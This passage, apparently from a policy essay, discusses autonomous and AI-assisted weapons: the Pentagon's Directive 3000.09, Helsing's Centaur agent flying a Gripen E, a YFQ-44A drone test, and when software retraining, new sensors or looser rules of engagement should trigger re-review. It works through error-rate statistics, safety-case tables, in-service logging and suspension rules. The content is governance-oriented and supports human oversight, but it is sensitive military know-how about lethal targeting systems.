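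As long as an operator selects every target, these aircraft count as semi-autonomous under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and don't need approval from the three senior officials. The operator may select "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a group, but a model of aircraft is too general a target.

ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A drone broad tactical instructions, and the drone's software worked out how to carry them out. The combat tasks were simulated. In a real fight, a pilot who ordered "attack those four aircraft" would be selecting the targets, while one who ordered "attack any fighter of that type" would be leaving the selection to the software. An update could allow the drone to accept the second order without any change to the airframe.

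### Centaur on the Gripen E

Saab's Gripen E is a crewed fighter, and Centaur is an AI agent from the German company Helsing that can fly it in combat. Saab (2025) announced three test flights, the first on 28 May 2025. Centaur controlled the aircraft, manoeuvred against an opponent beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that by the third flight, on 3 June, the opponent was a crewed Gripen D. The shots were simulated.

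Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that a safety pilot in the Gripen E could take over at any time. Saab wrote that Centaur "cued the pilot", which leaves the decision to shoot with a person. This is better evidence than the report's phrase "issued fire commands", which sounds as if the software made that decision.

Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) describes a production-standard aircraft flying in Swedish civil airspace. It is unclear what permission the Swedish authorities gave. A temporary flight-test permission could have relied heavily on the safety pilot, who could correct a bad turn. That pilot would be a much weaker safeguard against a bad firing cue, because the pilot can't see an opponent beyond visual range and may depend on the same sensors that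 misled the software.

Helsing trains Centaur by reinforcement learning, according to GovCon Exec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. The trials sensibly included changes to the mission and missing data. But American test procedures for military AI exclude reinforcement learning until better methods exist, so it is not obvious how anyone should retest Centaur after Helsing retrains it. Frequent updates make this harder, and Janes reports that Saab wants software it can turn around in "days and weeks rather than months and years". If each version is replaced after two weeks but its trials take three months, the safety case will always describe a version that is no longer in use.

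### When American rules require a new review

Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a previously approved autonomous weapon must go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets, or the countermeasures expected from an opponent, change enough to take it outside the earlier approval. A non-autonomous weapon that is converted into an autonomous one must also go through both reviews, unless it falls under one of the directive's exemptions.

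The directive also requires a legal review of any intended modification, including one to a semi-autonomous weapon. Article 36 covers any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" but does not define how much change makes a weapon new.

The table lists changes that can leave a platform clearance valid but undermine a claim about use. The sensor entry applies to a replacement that fits the old housing and draws the same power.

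| Change | How a wrong engagement could follow | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The software finds more army trucks but starts selecting ambulances it used to ignore | All the recognition trials, with some recordings the developers haven't seen |
| New target library | A newly added radar resembles one at a civil airport | Trials with the new targets and their civilian lookalikes; legal advice on the new targets |
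| New sensor | A tractor's warm engine looks like a tank's in the new thermal camera | Recognition trials with that camera, by day and night |
| Another theatre | Local farmers drive the truck that only soldiers drove in the last war | Trials with local vehicles, terrain and weather; a new estimate of how common real targets are |
| New opponent tactic | The enemy fits dummy rocket tubes to delivery vans | Red-team tests, then error rates with the tactic present |
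| Looser rules of engagement | The drone may now attack closer to houses, or on a lower confidence score | Error rates at the new setting; estimates of civilian harm; legal advice |
| No human approver | Mistakes that approvers used to catch become attacks | The software's error rate by itself; the senior reviews |

A system can move to another theatre, face a new enemy tactic or operate under looser rules of engagement without any change to its code. Engineers who track software versions won't notice these changes, so someone on the commander's staff has to tell them. The directive's five triggers don't include changes to rules of engagement or sensors, but a lawyer could reasonably treat looser rules as a new mission, and a new sensor usually means new algorithms.

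Removing the approver can have the largest effect of any change, though it may only require changing a setting. If approvers catch nine wrong nominations in ten, removing them makes wrong attacks ten times as frequent. The revised American targeting doctrine foresees AI starting actions under human monitoring, but it also states that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them, according to NDTV.

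The rule is hardest to apply where it requires changes to make the weapon "substantially differ" from the approved one, because the directive sets no threshold. Suppose each of ten updates raises the rate of wrong engagements by a tenth. No single update looks substantial, but together they raise the rate from one in 500 to about one in 190. Testers would struggle to detect any single increase, since reliably detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.22 per cent would take more than 800,000 independent trials of each version. The project should therefore compare each new version with the one that officials approved, not just with the previous one. Replaying the same recordings through both versions also helps, because engineers can then examine every object for which the results differ.

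### One update, step by step

Suppose the enemy reprograms one of the two radar types in the earlier example of the radar-hunting aircraft. The software no longer recognises that radar's signal, so the aircraft flies past the radar. The supplier retrains the recognition model and issues a new signal library. The search area, the missile and the airframe stay the same.

| Part of the safety case | Does the old evidence hold? | What to rerun | Who signs again |
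|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Yes | Checks of memory, timing and messages to the flight controls | The organisation responsible for the aircraft's design |
| Carriage and release | Yes | A check that the release command is unchanged | The same organisation, for that check only |
| Targeting function | No | All recognition trials, new recordings of the altered radar, and tests of the missile's own seeker against it | The independent testers |
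| Command | Partly | A search for civil transmitters that resemble the new signal; a briefing on what changed | The commander and legal adviser |
| Operating limits | Yes | One rehearsal of the boundary and time limit with the new software | The engineers responsible for the run-time monitor |
| Monitoring | Partly | A check that the records identify the new version | The officer who can stop the attacks |

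The owner of the main claim then has to accept or refuse the whole case. The original claim of no more than one wrong engagement in 500 needed 1,497 error-free trials. If those trials used recorded signals, engineers can replay the signals through the new software overnight.

Suppose the new version selects the wrong target twice, each time a weather radar of the same model. The 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is then about 0.42 per cent, more than twice the claimed maximum. The supplier can correct the fault, but the testers would need fresh recordings, because rerunning the same ones would show mainly that the software now handles those two signals. Alternatively, the commander could keep the aircraft out of range of every weather radar of that model. That would narrow the claim, and the testers would have to show that the remaining evidence supports the narrower version.

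American projects also have to check whether an update adds new "operating states", such as a mode in which the aircraft circles and waits for a radar to switch back on. The Pentagon's test office can order extra tests of each new state. If the update changes how the aircraft switches between states, the office may require an operational test of the whole system.

Whether the three senior officials must sign again depends on how they worded their first approval. If they approved "two radar types with the signals recorded in March", the approval does not cover the update. If they approved the two types "including later changes to their signals, provided that new software passes the same trials", it probably does. The second wording saves time without weakening the test, as long as the officials also specify who checks the results.

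A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Projects must also record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A team that decided which functions are safety-critical only by the danger to the aircraft could leave target recognition out of the required review.

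### What to watch in service

Before fielding, the officials who review an autonomous weapon have to verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use. The directive leaves most of the detail to the test office and the project. For the radar-hunting aircraft, a useful log would contain:

- the versions of the software and signal library
- the raw signals recorded before each selection, and any label the software considered and rejected
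- the aircraft's position, and any action by the run-time monitor
- each human approval or refusal, and how long the person took
- what the missile hit, and who confirmed it

A drone that destroys itself in the attack also destroys its log, so it must either transmit the important parts before impact, which heavy jamming may prevent, or have a second aircraft watch the strike.

Near misses are valuable because they happen more often than wrong engagements. They include a wrong nomination that an approver refused, an attack that someone called off after selection, a label that changed during the approach, and an attempt to fire across the boundary. The force can also run the software on aircraft that aren't attacking anything and count the civil radars it would have selected.

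Suppose approvers normally refuse 2 per cent of nominations because the target is wrong, or about four in every 200. If the rate stayed at 2 per cent, ten or more refusals would occur in about one batch of 200 in 130, so the force could suspend attacks when refusals reach ten. If the rate had tripled to 6 per cent, refusals would reach that limit in the first batch about three times in four. But these counts leave out every mistake the approver missed, so someone else has to re-examine a sample of the approved attacks, with better information than the approver had.

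Attacks should stop after a single confirmed wrong engagement that nobody can explain, and the suspension should cover every aircraft with the same software. They should also stop the first time the records are lost, a new decoy appears that the testers have never tried, or a working drone is captured. The evidence should have an expiry date, so that attacks are suspended if nobody renews it.

A government officer needs the power to order that suspension. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on military AI aims to stop suppliers from disabling, degrading or materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects crews from losing a system during a battle and prevents suppliers from quietly installing a retrained model. It also means that a supplier who discovers a dangerous flaw, even at night, has to reach an official and get approval before disabling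 or materially modifying the system.

According to KJZZ, the audit of ten Pentagon AI projects found that three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously, and six had identified risks in using theirs operationally.

### The cost of waiting

Commanders have a strong argument for quick updates because the old version can be the more dangerous one. If the enemy starts using decoys that make a drone attack farm trucks, each week spent reviewing the fix prolongs those attacks. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by requiring testers to demonstrate, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

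The other danger is that a hurried update brings in a worse fault. Suppose decoys make the current software attack wrongly in 2 per cent of cases, and the force makes ten attacks a day. A new version should cut that to 0.5 per cent, but there is one chance in ten that it has a serious flaw and will be wrong in 20 per cent of attacks. If nobody notices the flaw in use, the expected number of wrong attacks over 30 days is:

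- 7.4 if the force installs the new version at once
- 6 if it keeps the old version during a 30-day review
- 2.4 if it tests for three days, then installs the new version unless the tests reveal the flaw

The short test is the best option because serious flaws are easy to find. Software that is wrong in 20 per cent of cases has about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing 30 independent trials without an error. Three days may be too short to confirm the 0.5 per cent figure, which takes about 600 error-free trials, so the force should continue testing and limit the number of attacks until the testing is finished. It could also stop attacking for those three days, if the military consequences are bearable.

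With different numbers, a different option would be better, but the force can do this calculation only if someone has estimated the risk on both sides. Recent American policy on counter-drone weapons puts more weight on the risk of delay. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the responsible task force, who said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". According to ExecutiveGov, commanders are to weigh the danger of waiting alongside the danger of using the weapon. An official who rejects a request must give a signed explanation, and a request that gets no answer within 30 days goes to the defence secretary's office.

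This is reasonable when small drones are already flying over a base. The same approach would be riskier for the directive on autonomous weapons, which the White House has ordered the Pentagon to revise. A week after that order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. A simple safeguard would be to require a signed explanation for each approval as well as each refusal, naming the software version, the trials it passed and the conditions in which those results no longer apply.
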